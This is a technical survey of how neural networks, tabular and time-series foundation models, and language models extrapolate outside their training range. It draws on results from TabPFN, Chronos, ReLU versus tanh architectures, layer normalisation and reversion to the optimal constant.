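A prior-fitted network is a neural network that learns to do this kind of updating. The best-known example is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain its method in *TabPFN*. TabPFN's developers generated about 130 million synthetic datasets and split each into a context, whose outputs the network is given, and queries, whose outputs it must predict. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true outputs. To minimise this loss on average, the network must output the posterior predictive distribution, which weights each function in the synthetic collection in proportion to how well it explains the context.

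After this pretraining, the network's parameters stay fixed. The user supplies a new table as context, and the network makes its predictions in one pass, which researchers call in-context learning. The collection of synthetic datasets plays the role of the kernel. Suppose that, among the pretraining functions that pass close to the eleven points, half continue to 30 at x = 15 and half level off at 20. Under squared error, the best prediction is 25, which neither kind of function would give.

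These models have to extrapolate when a query lies outside the range of the examples in its context, or when the whole context lies outside the range of the pretraining data. A Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel extrapolates only in the first case, because shifting every input by the same amount leaves its covariances unchanged.

Small transformers (the type of network behind language models) show the second problem. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) tested transformers pretrained on linear functions ax + b with inputs between 0 and 1. The test function was 1.5x + 1.5, whose coefficients were within the pretraining ranges. Predictions were accurate for contexts in familiar intervals but failed abruptly when the inputs moved into an unseen one. They also worsened on the interval from −1 to 0, where the inputs are no larger in magnitude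 than in pretraining, so large numbers alone cannot explain the failure. A least-squares line would have handled these shifts easily.

Extra examples can even make predictions worse. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) describes a test with queries between −π and π, in which the researchers added ten correct examples from outside that interval, either before or after the usual twenty. Predictions inside the interval became much worse in both cases.

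Generalizing to new functions is different from generalizing to new inputs. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, pretrained transformers on linear functions from a limited part of the space of all such functions. When pretraining diversity was low, the transformers could learn only functions like those in pretraining. Above a certain diversity, they switched to a solution that worked for the entire space. This is encouraging, but the new functions were still linear, so they belonged to the same family as the functions from which the transformers had learned their prior.

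### Tabular models and their output bins

TabPFN does not output a single number. It divides the possible outputs into a fixed set of bins and gives a probability to each, as *Multitask-Informed Prior for In-Context Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) explains. If the bins have centres c₁, ..., c_K and probabilities p₁, ..., p_K, the mean prediction is, to a close approximation,

p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + ... + p_Kc_K

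The mean is again a weighted average with nonnegative weights that sum to one, so, as with decision trees, it cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. Here those values are bin centres instead of training outputs, so the limit depends on how far the bins extend. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) describes this design for version 2.5, and *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a later version, describes it too. Other tabular models, such as TabICL-v2, output quantiles.

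To see how TabPFN v2 behaves beyond its examples, Zhang and colleagues gave it 11 or 31 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, with a little noise, and asked for predictions from −4.5 to 4.5. Its predictions stayed at roughly the level of the last output, while those of a Gaussian process with prior mean zero quickly returned to zero. The kernels that the Gaussian process could choose from did not include a linear one, so it had no way to continue a line. Both methods also gave 95% ranges. Outside the interval from −1 to 1, these contained the following shares of new outputs:

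| True function | TabPFN v2, with 11 and 31 points | Gaussian process, with 11 and 31 points |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 93%, 98% | 56%, 72% |
| Quadratic | 43%, 68% | 4%, 8% |
| Step from 0 to 1 | 100%, 100% | 94%, 100% |
| Joined line segments | 100%, 100% | 30%, 53% |

TabPFN's uncertainty ranges were much more reliable, but mainly because they were so wide. For the straight line, they averaged five to six units, although the line rises by only two units over the training interval. For the quadratic with 31 points, they averaged almost 12 units, although the true outputs in training lay between 0 and 1. Ranges that wide require bins far above the largest training output, so the range of the bins cannot explain why the mean stayed near the last output.

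*From Tables to Time* (Hoo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) traces the flat predictions to pretraining. The developers split each synthetic dataset at random into context and queries, so the query outputs typically fell within the range of the context outputs. The training loss therefore rarely depended on continuing a trend, and pretraining did little to teach the network to do so.

Hoo and his co-authors turned TabPFN v2 into a forecaster, TabPFN-TS, by presenting a time series as a table with one row per time step. The columns hold the position in the series and pairs of sines and cosines that encode the hour, weekday, month and other cycles. On synthetic series with 800 known points and 200 to predict, TabPFN-TS continued seasonal patterns very well but could not continue linear or exponential trends beyond the range of outputs it had seen. Adding a column that followed the trend did not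 help.

The seasonal success depends on the input columns. A future Monday in March has nearly the same sines and cosines as earlier Mondays in March, so the query is close to the examples, just as under a periodic kernel. In a test of this idea, TabPFN had to reconstruct the waves sin(nt) for n from 1 to 24. With only sin(t) as an input column, it recovered the waves with odd n but not those with even n. With both sin(t) and cos(t), it recovered them all. The times t and π − t have the same sine, and the odd waves take equal values at those two times, but the even waves take opposite values, so no function of sin(t) can fit them.

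Later versions can go further. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 100 school word problems and 14 competition problems into programs that compute an exact answer from varying inputs, such as a price after discount and tax. For each problem, they sorted a sample of 128 rows by answer, gave the models the lowest 102, and asked them to predict the answers for the highest 26. Most queries kept each main input within its training range, but because the inputs determine the answer, a query whose answer is above every training answer must have a combination of inputs outside the training region.

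R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always giving the average of the query answers, and negative for anything worse. On the school problems, TabPFN v2 had a median R² of −1.34, not much better than repeating the largest training answer (−1.67). Version 2.5 reached 0.76, the only positive median among nine tabular methods. It often followed the trend well beyond the training answers, so models of this kind don't inevitably flatten.

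But version 2.5 rarely found the rule. Rounded to the nearest whole number, its predictions were correct for 7.8% of the high-answer queries, compared with 39.5% of queries chosen at random. Increasing the sample from 128 to 2,048 rows raised accuracy by 22.5 percentage points on the random queries but by only 0.4 on the high-answer ones. The four tree methods, which cannot continue a trend, got at most 0.2% right.

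### Time-series models

Chronos, a family of forecasting models from Amazon, originally had an even stricter output format than TabPFN's. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) explains that the first version converts each value of a series into one of a fixed number of bins, then predicts the next bin as a language model predicts the next word. If a series grows past the last bin, the model cannot represent the new values. Newer Chronos models and competitors such as Moirai don't use bins.

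Pretrained models still tend to flatten trends. Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, built synthetic series from a known trend, a seasonal pattern and noise, and divided the slope of each model's 24-step forecast by the true slope. A ratio of 1 means the forecast continues the trend correctly, and 0 means it is flat. Cherif compared the models with exponential smoothing, a classical method that estimates the current level and slope of a series and extends them in a straight line.

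| True trend | Chronos-Bolt-small | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| Levelling off | 0.49 | 1.34 |
| Exponential | 0.36 | 0.98 |

With a ratio of 0.80, a forecast for the running example would reach 28 at x = 15, between the flat answer and the straight line. We would expect such a forecast from a prior in which some trends continue and others stop. How much this prior hurts accuracy depends on the series. On 36 real series, Chronos-Bolt had the lowest average error of all the methods, including exponential smoothing, but most of its advantage came from series with weak trends. It won on 78% of those and only 44% of the strongly trending ones. Models that flatten will therefore score well on a benchmark made up mostly of weak trends. This may also be why TabPFN-TS ranks close to the leading models on a large forecasting benchmark even though it cannot continue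 a trend.

Cherif tested only small models, but expects larger ones to show the same pattern because it comes from the training objective. The newest evidence partly supports this. In *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026), Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues tested three larger models, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, on simple synthetic series with 208 known steps and 48 to predict. On trends and cycles, the forecasts erred toward the historical mean 69% of the time for Chronos-2, 66% for Toto and 80% for Moirai, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. This measure counts the direction of the errors, not their size, so a nearly perfect forecast can still score badly. Chronos-2 handled straight lines well. The clearest failure was on exponential growth, where all three models' forecasts rose too slowly.

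Moirai had the strongest pull towards the mean even though it doesn't bin its values, which also suggests the cause may lie in what these models learned. Ghoroghchian and colleagues checked this by training Chronos-2 further on exponential series, which reduced its errors on such series by more than 50%. The model's input rescaling therefore doesn't prevent it from representing exponential growth. But training it further on all 28 of their series types together brought only marginal gains. They suspect that the architecture is a bottleneck, but concede that longer training might help.

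*Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) links Chronos-2's behaviour more directly to its pretraining data. The model preserved the drift of a random walk and the wavelength of an oscillator across the full range of settings, but it overestimated persistence (how long a disturbance lasts) when persistence was low. The synthetic part of its training data leans heavily towards cyclical series. One of the generators, KernelSynth, draws series from Gaussian processes with randomly combined kernels, so Chronos-2 partly learned a mixture of the kernels that a statistician would otherwise choose by hand.

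### Language models given rows of numbers

A language model writes its answer digit by digit, so no set of bins limits the size of the number. Its performance depends on whether it can work out a rule from the examples. Cheng and colleagues gave the same school-problem tables, as text, to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025 and that is much weaker than the strongest current models. It answered 39.2% of the high-answer queries exactly, compared with 8.9% for TabPFN v2.5.

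The language model's results were almost all or nothing. It answered every query correctly on 32 problems and none on 49, and its errors on those 49 were so large that its median R² over all problems was −1.25, far below TabPFN's. A user who needs a rough forecast might therefore prefer TabPFN, while one who needs exact answers and can check them might prefer the language model. The prompt also included the column names and an identifier that named the source of the problems, and the language model may have taken hints from these.

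The most successful method in the test was PySR, which has no pretraining and searches for a formula built from basic arithmetic operations, rounding down and absolute values. It found 76.1% of the high answers and solved 72 of the 100 school problems completely. It did nearly as well when the main inputs were outside their training range (69.8%) as when they were inside it (76.5%). Its assumption that a short arithmetic formula holds everywhere is true of most school word problems. On the competition problems, where the programs involve steps that its formulas express badly, it got 15.7%.

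## Neural networks far from the data: why the architecture decides between a line and a plateau

PySR's formulas can keep producing new values outside the training range because a formula applies at every input. A neural network is also a formula, with a fixed layout and adjustable numbers. Far from the data, the shape of its output depends mainly on the functions in that layout.

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function called the activation. With one input and one layer of m units, the output is

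f(x) = c + a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + ... + aₘσ(wₘx + bₘ)

Here σ is the activation. Training adjusts all the other constants by gradient descent, a long series of small steps that lower the training loss. The ReLU activation, max(0, z), is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid has the same shape but rises from 0 to 1.

### Two units by hand

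This network has two ReLU units, and it passes through all eleven points of the running example whatever the value of a:

f(x) = 2 max(0, x) + a max(0, x − 12)

The second unit outputs zero until x = 12, so the data do not constrain its output weight a. From x = 12 onwards the slope is 2 + a, which makes the prediction 30 + 3a at x = 15. The line continues if a is 0, whereas the prediction stays flat at 24 if a is −2.

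A network with two tanh units can fit the same points almost as well:

f(x) = 10 + 11.2 tanh(x/7) + 11.2 tanh((x − 10)/7)

It misses each of the eleven outputs by about 0.02 at most. As x grows, both tanh terms approach 1, so the prediction approaches 10 + 11.2 + 11.2 = 32.4.

| x | ReLU, a = 0 | ReLU, a = −2 | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 19.98 |
| 15 | 30 | 24 | 27.8 |
| 20 | 40 | 24 | 31.1 |
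| 30 | 60 | 24 | 32.3 |

The tanh network flattens well beyond the data and well above the largest training output. A decision tree can do neither. The network's plateau depends on its output weights, which training adjusted to fit the data between 0 and 10.

A ReLU network of any width and depth becomes exactly linear far enough along any ray from the origin. The network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and applies one linear formula in each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that every such ray eventually stays in a single region. A ray that leaves a convex region can never re-enter it, so with finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stop changing regions.

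In a deep tanh or sigmoid network, the units of the first layer approach fixed values as the input grows, so every later layer receives nearly constant inputs. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that the gap between the output and its final value shrinks exponentially. In the example above, it shrinks by about a quarter with each further unit of x. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) notes that its proofs work for any continuous activation that behaves like ReLU or tanh for large inputs, so none of these networks can continue a sine wave.

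### What trained networks do

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) describe both outcomes as the network extending its last piece beyond the data, whether that piece is a sloping line or a saturated constant. They trained three networks with 64 units each on y = x², for x from −3 to 3. The ReLU network continued in a straight line. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so the best it could do was roughly 6x − 9, which is 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although no training output was above 9.

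The third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. A single GELU unit grows on one side and goes to zero on the other. The network had 34 units with positive input weights, which grew on the right, and 30 with negative ones, which grew on the left. Its output therefore grew on both sides, with slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 and x = −200, the outputs were about 1,100 and 1,180, compared with a true value of 40,000. Of 15 networks trained across a range of widths, 14 grew on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights and flattened on the left.

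Outside the training range, a prediction that levels off can be more accurate than one that keeps growing. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) reports on networks trained to predict the settlement of soil under a load. This settlement slows down and approaches a final value. All the networks fitted the training data well. Beyond that data, the typical error was 104 mm for the ReLU network, whose predictions kept growing, and 32 mm for the tanh and sigmoid networks, whose predictions levelled off too early.

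Rocha and colleagues claim runaway growth only for regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers, partly because the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs often return to a constant near the average instead.

### Which line gradient descent picks

The geometry guarantees a straight line but doesn't determine its slope. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) analysed how training affects the slope. Their theorems concern very wide networks trained in very small steps. In that limit, the trained network's prediction, averaged over random starting weights, equals the mean prediction of a Gaussian process. The kernel of that process, the neural tangent kernel, depends only on the architecture, so choosing an architecture also means choosing a kernel.

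Their first theorem is about a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error. Take any direction v and move out along it to the point tv. As t grows,

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β h

for every further step h, where the slope β depends on the direction. The difference from a straight line shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The line is a limit here because an infinitely wide network can have kinks arbitrarily far out.

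To see how soon real networks become linear, the researchers trained ReLU networks on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions of one, two or eight inputs, using more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each trained network, they drew 5,000 random directions and took about 100 predictions along each, from the edge of the training support to about eleven times as far out. They then fitted a straight line to the predictions in each direction. The line had an R² above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. This result is meaningful, but a high R² is easier to reach than it sounds. A straight line fitted to x² itself over the same range would have an R² of about 0.96.

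Linear extrapolation helps if the true function is linear, but only with suitable training data. Xu and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the wide network recovers a linear function everywhere if the training support includes a connected region that meets every direction from the origin. They also show that, with d inputs, 2d points can be enough for exact recovery, such as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the plane.

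Ordinary linear regression through the origin needs only d points. The ReLU network needs more because each unit is active on only one side of its kink, so a slope learned on one side may not hold on the other. For example, 2 max(0, x) fits the eleven points perfectly but gives 0 at x = −5, where the line 2x gives −10.

The experiments supported the condition. Networks trained on 10,000 points covering all directions extrapolated linear functions well, from ranges of ±5 or ±10 out to ±20 or ±50. Errors were often much larger when the researchers fixed one input at 0.1 or restricted some inputs to positive values. Such gaps are easy to overlook because many quantities, including prices, ages and weights, are never negative. The missing directions matter less if the test inputs are also positive.

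The activation can also match a curved target. A two-layer network with the activation z² extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer version did not, because stacking squares produces polynomials of higher degree. Tanh networks extrapolated tanh functions if the training range was wide enough, but they did not extrapolate other functions. In each case, the user has to know the shape of the target function before choosing the network.

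### Graph networks and linear steps

Xu and colleagues also wanted to explain why some graph neural networks had succeeded on tasks that are far from linear, such as finding shortest paths in graphs larger than any in training. A graph neural network works on nodes joined by edges. It repeatedly updates each node's state by applying a small feedforward network to information from the node's neighbours and combining the results.

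The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves the shortest-path problem with a similar update:

distance to u = smallest value, over neighbours v, of (distance to v + length of the edge from v to u)

Suppose u has two neighbours, one at distance 30 with an edge of length 9 and the other at distance 36 with an edge of length 1. The candidates are 39 and 37, so the new distance is 37. If the graph network combines the neighbours' results by taking the minimum, its feedforward part has to learn only the addition, which is linear. If it combines them by summing, the feedforward part has to produce the effect of a minimum, which isn't linear, and it will fail outside the training range.

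Xu and colleagues trained networks on graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths from 1 to 5, then tested them on graphs with 50 to 70 nodes, including some with edge lengths up to 10. Networks that took minimums extrapolated well, and those that summed did not. When the task was to find the largest number of neighbours of any node, networks needed to take the maximum instead to extrapolate well. For that task, Xu and colleagues prove that a simple network with a maximum at the end learns the correct function if the training graphs are varied enough. A training set of only cycles, for example, is not varied enough, because every node in a cycle has two neighbours.

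Changing the inputs can have the same effect as changing the network. In a third task, a network predicted the velocities of three bodies under gravity. It failed on masses and distances outside the training range when it received only masses, positions and velocities. It did better when the researchers also supplied, for each pair of bodies, the mass of one times the displacement between them, divided by the distance cubed. This feature adds no information, but it makes the remaining calculation nearly linear. It is most of Newton's law of gravity, so the researchers had supplied the hard part of the extrapolation.

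### Why classifiers become more confident

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is the first logit minus the second.

In a ReLU network, D eventually follows a straight line along any ray. If D is 0.5t at distance t, the classifier is 73% confident at t = 2, 99.3% confident at t = 10 and 99.995% confident at t = 20. The probability levels off near 100% because D keeps growing. Hein and colleagues prove that confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray, under the mild condition that no two classes have the same slopes in any region. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the effect further out.

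To test this, they took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values by increasing amounts until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median multiple was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 28.1 for house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two collections of small photographs. Most of the resulting inputs were not valid images, because they had pixels brighter than white. Even after they brought the pixel values back into the valid range, the classifiers were more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

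Training can delay the effect. When Hein and colleagues also trained the classifiers to give all classes equal probability on noise images and on the worst cases near them, the median multiple rose to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digits, 49.8 for the house numbers and 45.3 for one photo collection, but stayed at 9.9 for the other. The theorem still applies because these are still ReLU networks. In networks built from Gaussian bumps centred on the training points, the logits instead shrink to zero far from the data, so all classes become equally likely, much as a Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel returns to its prior.

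### How normalisation layers bound the output

Layer normalisation rescales the values in a layer separately for each input. It replaces each value zᵢ with

(zᵢ − mean of the layer) / (standard deviation of the layer)

If three units have the values x, 2x and 6x, layer normalisation turns them into about −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39 for every positive x, so anything computed from the results is constant. If the units also have biases, the results approach these values as x grows. Batch normalisation, another common type, does not have this effect, because it uses fixed averages after training, which makes it a linear step.

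*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses how very wide networks extrapolate. Without layer normalisation, the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network grows with the size of the inputs, like the linear kernel, and some training sets make the average prediction grow without limit. With at least one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the kernel is bounded, and so is the average prediction for any training set. The proven bound on the prediction increases with the number of training points and the size of their outputs, so it may be far above any output in the data. The guarantee also depends on how the network is trained, because some weights that fit the data equally well give arbitrarily large outputs even with layer normalisation.

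In experiments with ordinary networks trained on a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic, the standard ReLU network extended the trend from the edge of the data. The predictions of every network with layer normalisation soon flattened, wherever the layer was placed. This flattening made predictions worse on the straight line, and Ziomek and colleagues point out that a bounded prediction is not necessarily correct.

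Layer normalisation did help on real protein data. The models learned to predict a measure of structural difference from nine properties of each protein, using only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. On larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation had an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for the standard network and 0.27 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. All of them scored about 0.6 on smaller proteins. Ziomek and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer extreme predictions. That can't be the whole explanation, because boosted trees are also flat outside their training range and did worst.

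*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* reports that small transformers, given examples of a linear or polynomial function, follow the function up to a point and then level off at fixed limits, which are the same whatever examples the prompt contains. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) measured limits of about ±13.7 for a larger model and ±12 for a smaller one, and conjectures that the models memorise the largest and smallest values from pretraining. Layer normalisation, which transformers normally apply many times, may explain the limits. If it comes just before the output, it gives the final vector a fixed length, so a linear readout of that vector cannot exceed some maximum. Pretraining would then determine that maximum through the readout weights.

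### How training points influence a distant prediction

The neural tangent kernel describes an idealised network, but a similar kernel exists for any network during training. For two inputs x and x′, the gradient kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x. To calculate it, one finds how sensitive each of the two outputs is to every weight, multiplies the two sensitivities for each weight, and adds up the products. With squared error, one small step changes the prediction at x by approximately

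−(2η/n) × [K(x, x₁)r₁ + ... + K(x, xₙ)rₙ]

where η is the step size and rᵢ is the current error at training point i, the prediction minus the true output. Pedro Domingos showed in 2020 that adding up all the steps gives the whole trained prediction, apart from the network's initial output. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the result to the randomised training methods that people actually use. The prediction is still a weighted sum over training points, but unlike in a kernel smoother, the weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so the output can leave the training range.

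According to Guo and colleagues, extrapolation fails when an output depends on weights, or combinations of weights, that no training point affects. They trained a network of six ReLU units on y = 2x + 1, with inputs from 0 to 1.98. When all six units started with their kinks at x = 1, the test error fell steadily. When one unit instead started with its kink at x = 2, just outside the data, it output zero for every training point, so training never changed it. For inputs above 2, that unit became active with its initial weights, and the test error remained higher.

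The constant a in the two-unit example works the same way. Gradient descent would leave it at its random starting value, so repeated training runs would give different predictions at x = 15, all with zero training loss. If the starting values average to zero, these predictions average 30, but any single run's prediction may be far from that. The wide-network theorems also describe averages over starting weights, so a single run may differ from what they describe.

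Guo and colleagues also applied the kernel to classifiers of handwritten digits. When they trained a network on the digits 0 to 4, those digits formed separate clusters by sensitivity, while 5 to 9 did not. A network trained on all ten handwritten digits was fairly accurate on printed versions of 0 to 5 and 8 but poor on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy was higher on printed digits with greater kernel similarity to the handwritten ones. Five unseen letters had low similarity to every digit.

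These tests suggest that the kernel can identify inputs that training barely affected, but they don't show that it can predict the size of the error. The paper's main theorem on generalization has limited relevance to disjoint support because it concerns the average error over the training distribution. Its assumptions also exclude ReLU, so the six-unit experiment illustrates the idea without testing the theorem.

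### What more data inside the region changes

Rocha and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 12 units on x² between −3 and 3, using 5, 10, 25 or 150 points. With more points, the error inside that range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12, so nearly all of the improvement came from placing them better. Outside the range, extra points can at most bring the slope of the last piece closer to the slope of the curve at the edge. The tangent at x = 3, the line 6x − 9, has exactly that slope but is still 9 units too low at x = 6.

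Data inside a training window never determine the true function outside it, as *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) also points out. More data from that window can therefore improve a distant prediction only if the way the network extrapolates happens to suit the true function.

The absolute value |x| is such a function, with two straight pieces that meet at zero. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero extrapolates it with almost no error. Training still has to find the right pieces, and Xu and colleagues show one network that extrapolated |x| correctly and another, with different training settings, that did not. The function's corners must also lie within the training range. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth wave will not reproduce the other forty-seven, even if it has enough units to represent them all.

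## Neural networks with high-dimensional inputs: the return to the best constant guess

Even a small colour photograph has about 3,000 inputs, compared with one for a sawtooth wave. Networks that take images or text often do something other than continue in a line or saturate at the edge of the data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that as high-dimensional inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend to move towards the optimal constant solution, the value that would be the best guess for someone who never saw the inputs.

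### What the best constant is

The optimal constant solution is the constant c that makes the average training loss as small as possible:

(1/n) × [loss(c, y₁) + loss(c, y₂) + ... + loss(c, yₙ)]

The best constant guess depends on the loss. Under squared error, a constant guess c has an average loss of (c − 10)² + 40 in the running example, so the best guess is 10, the mean of the eleven outputs.

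A network trained with a Gaussian likelihood outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Its loss at one point is log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ². The best constant values of μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training outputs, which are 10 and 6.3 here. They give a 95% range from −2.4 to 22.4, the same range that the Gaussian process with a short length scale gave at x = 15.

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The best constant guess under this loss gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training set. If 70% of the training photographs show cats and 30% show dogs, the best constant guess is 70% cat and 30% dog for every photograph.

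The constant resembles a Gaussian process's prior mean, but nobody chooses it directly, because the loss and the training outputs determine it. Networks trained with cross-entropy or a Gaussian likelihood show the reversion as lower confidence or a wider predicted range, while those trained with squared error output only a number. Rocha and colleagues point out that a plausible value from the middle of the output range arouses less suspicion than a line that visibly diverges.

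### The experiments

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested each on data that differed from its training set:

| Training data | Test data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same kind of photographs with added corruptions | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Artistic renditions and sketches | ResNet50 |
| Product pictures of furniture | Photographs, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
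| Animals, and separately objects (two datasets) | The same classes, but different subclasses | ResNet18 |
| Skin lesions | Patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
| Faces, to predict age | Blurred faces | VGG-style |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | DistilBERT |

DistilBERT is a small transformer for text, and the others are convolutional networks for images. The researchers used cross-entropy for classification, Gaussian likelihood for predicting numbers, and squared error for a task with rewards.

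A simple classifier, trained to tell the test set from the training data, provided a score for how far apart the two were. For images, the classifier used features from a separate pretrained network. The score is the average probability of "test set" that the classifier assigns to the test examples. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

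For the distance between a prediction and the constant, they used the squared difference in the reward task. In the other tasks they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a classifier is

q₁ log(q₁/p₁) + ... + q_K log(q_K/p_K)

where q₁, ..., q_K are the predicted probabilities and p₁, ..., p_K are the class shares in training. With two equally common classes, a 99% confident prediction has a distance of 0.64, a 60% confident one has 0.02, and an even split has 0.

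Predictions were closer to the constant on test sets with higher scores. Kang and colleagues found this trend for all three losses, for images and text, and for both types of network, with five training runs per model. They do not offer a rule for how far predictions move at a given score, and say they cannot yet characterise when or how far predictions revert.

The networks with a Gaussian likelihood predicted a larger spread as the researchers rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs, which would not happen if the outputs of the last layer merely shrank towards zero. A classifier can't rule out that explanation when the classes are equally common, because shrinking outputs would lead it to give every class the same probability, which is also the best constant guess.

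The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the test reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks are usually less confident about the examples they get wrong, so this selection could have produced part of the effect.

Most of these shifts are changes of style, corruptions or new subgroups, and they need not put the test inputs outside the training support. A score near 1 doesn't show that the inputs are outside it. Suppose a test set consists entirely of one type of image that makes up 1% of the training data. On such an image, the test density is 100 times the training density, so an ideal classifier would give a probability of 100/101 and the score would be 0.99, even though the test support lies entirely inside the training support. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their score can be misleading in cases like this. The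 experiments therefore show what happens as inputs become unusual, and only the most extreme shifts, if any, involve disjoint support.

### Why the output falls back on the biases

The weights of a layer form a matrix W, which multiplies the incoming features before the layer adds its biases. W can respond strongly to some directions of its input and hardly at all to others. In a trained network, the features of familiar inputs tend to lie along the few directions to which the next matrix responds, but training does not ensure this for unfamiliar inputs.

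Suppose that the last layer receives two features and computes

output = 10 + 2 × (feature 1) + 0 × (feature 2)

The features (5, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 5) all have length 5, but the outputs are 20, 16 and 10. The output falls back to the bias as the features turn away from the direction the layer uses.

The effect compounds across layers. If each of four layers passes on only 60% as much of an unfamiliar signal as of a familiar one, the unfamiliar signal ends up 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% as strong. If a familiar signal would raise the output from 10 to 20, the unfamiliar one raises it only to 11.3.

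Kang and colleagues measured these steps on rotated digits and noisy photographs. In the later layers, the average squared length of W × features, relative to its value on training data, fell as the shift increased, and it fell further with each layer. The share of the features lying along the matrix's strongest directions also fell. They then set the features in one of the last layers to zero, so that only the biases from there on determined the output. That output was close to the optimal constant for both cross-entropy and squared error. They saw the same patterns in a larger network trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions.

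The training loss alone does not make the biases match the optimal constant. For a linear last layer trained with squared error, the best bias is the average output minus the average contribution of the features, so it equals the average output only if the features contribute zero on average. In the running example, 2x and 10 + 2(x − 5) describe the same line, but the feature is x in the first and x − 5 in the second. Setting the feature to zero gives 0 in the first and 10 in the second. So a network could fit its data perfectly and still output a value far from the optimal constant when its features are zero.

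### A theorem for simplified networks

Kang and colleagues also analysed a deep ReLU network without biases, trained in infinitesimally small steps to separate two classes labelled −1 and +1. All inputs have length 1 or less. If the network is deep and wide enough, training tends to produce weight matrices that each respond to almost only one direction.

Their theorem gives a bound on the outputs for unfamiliar inputs. For each layer there is a single direction, and if the part of the features along it has an average length of at most ε in any one layer, then the average size of the output is at most about

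C₀ × (ε + C₂^(−1/L) × √((L + 1)/L))

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants. The intended conclusion is that features only need to miss the right direction once for the output to collapse.

The argument for this conclusion has three gaps. First, the claim that unfamiliar inputs miss the direction is a hypothesis supported by the researchers' measurements, and the theorem does not prove it. Second, the proof assumes that training finds the best possible solution to an optimisation problem, but the earlier results it builds on guarantee only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for one. Third, the second term in the brackets approaches 1 rather than 0 as the network gets deeper. The training outputs in this setting have a size of at least 1, so the bound as printed does not force the outputs for unfamiliar inputs to be smaller. Using a tighter term from an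 earlier line of the proof, which does go to 0 with depth, would repair this step.

A further result is that, in a network with one bias in its last layer, training makes this bias proportional to the sum of the labels of the training points closest to the decision boundary. If those points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, the bias has the same sign as the optimal constant, and both are zero when the classes are balanced. The result does not determine the size of the bias, so the evidence that real networks return to the optimal constant comes more from the measurements than from the theory.

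### When predictions move away from the constant

An earlier workshop version of the paper was titled *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*, and the final version describes two exceptions. One is adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the classifier fail. For handwritten digits, these images were easier to tell apart from the training data than ordinary test images, but the predictions on them were further from the constant. Their features were also larger in every layer. A likely reason is that the attack searches for changes that the weights respond to strongly, which undoes the misalignment.

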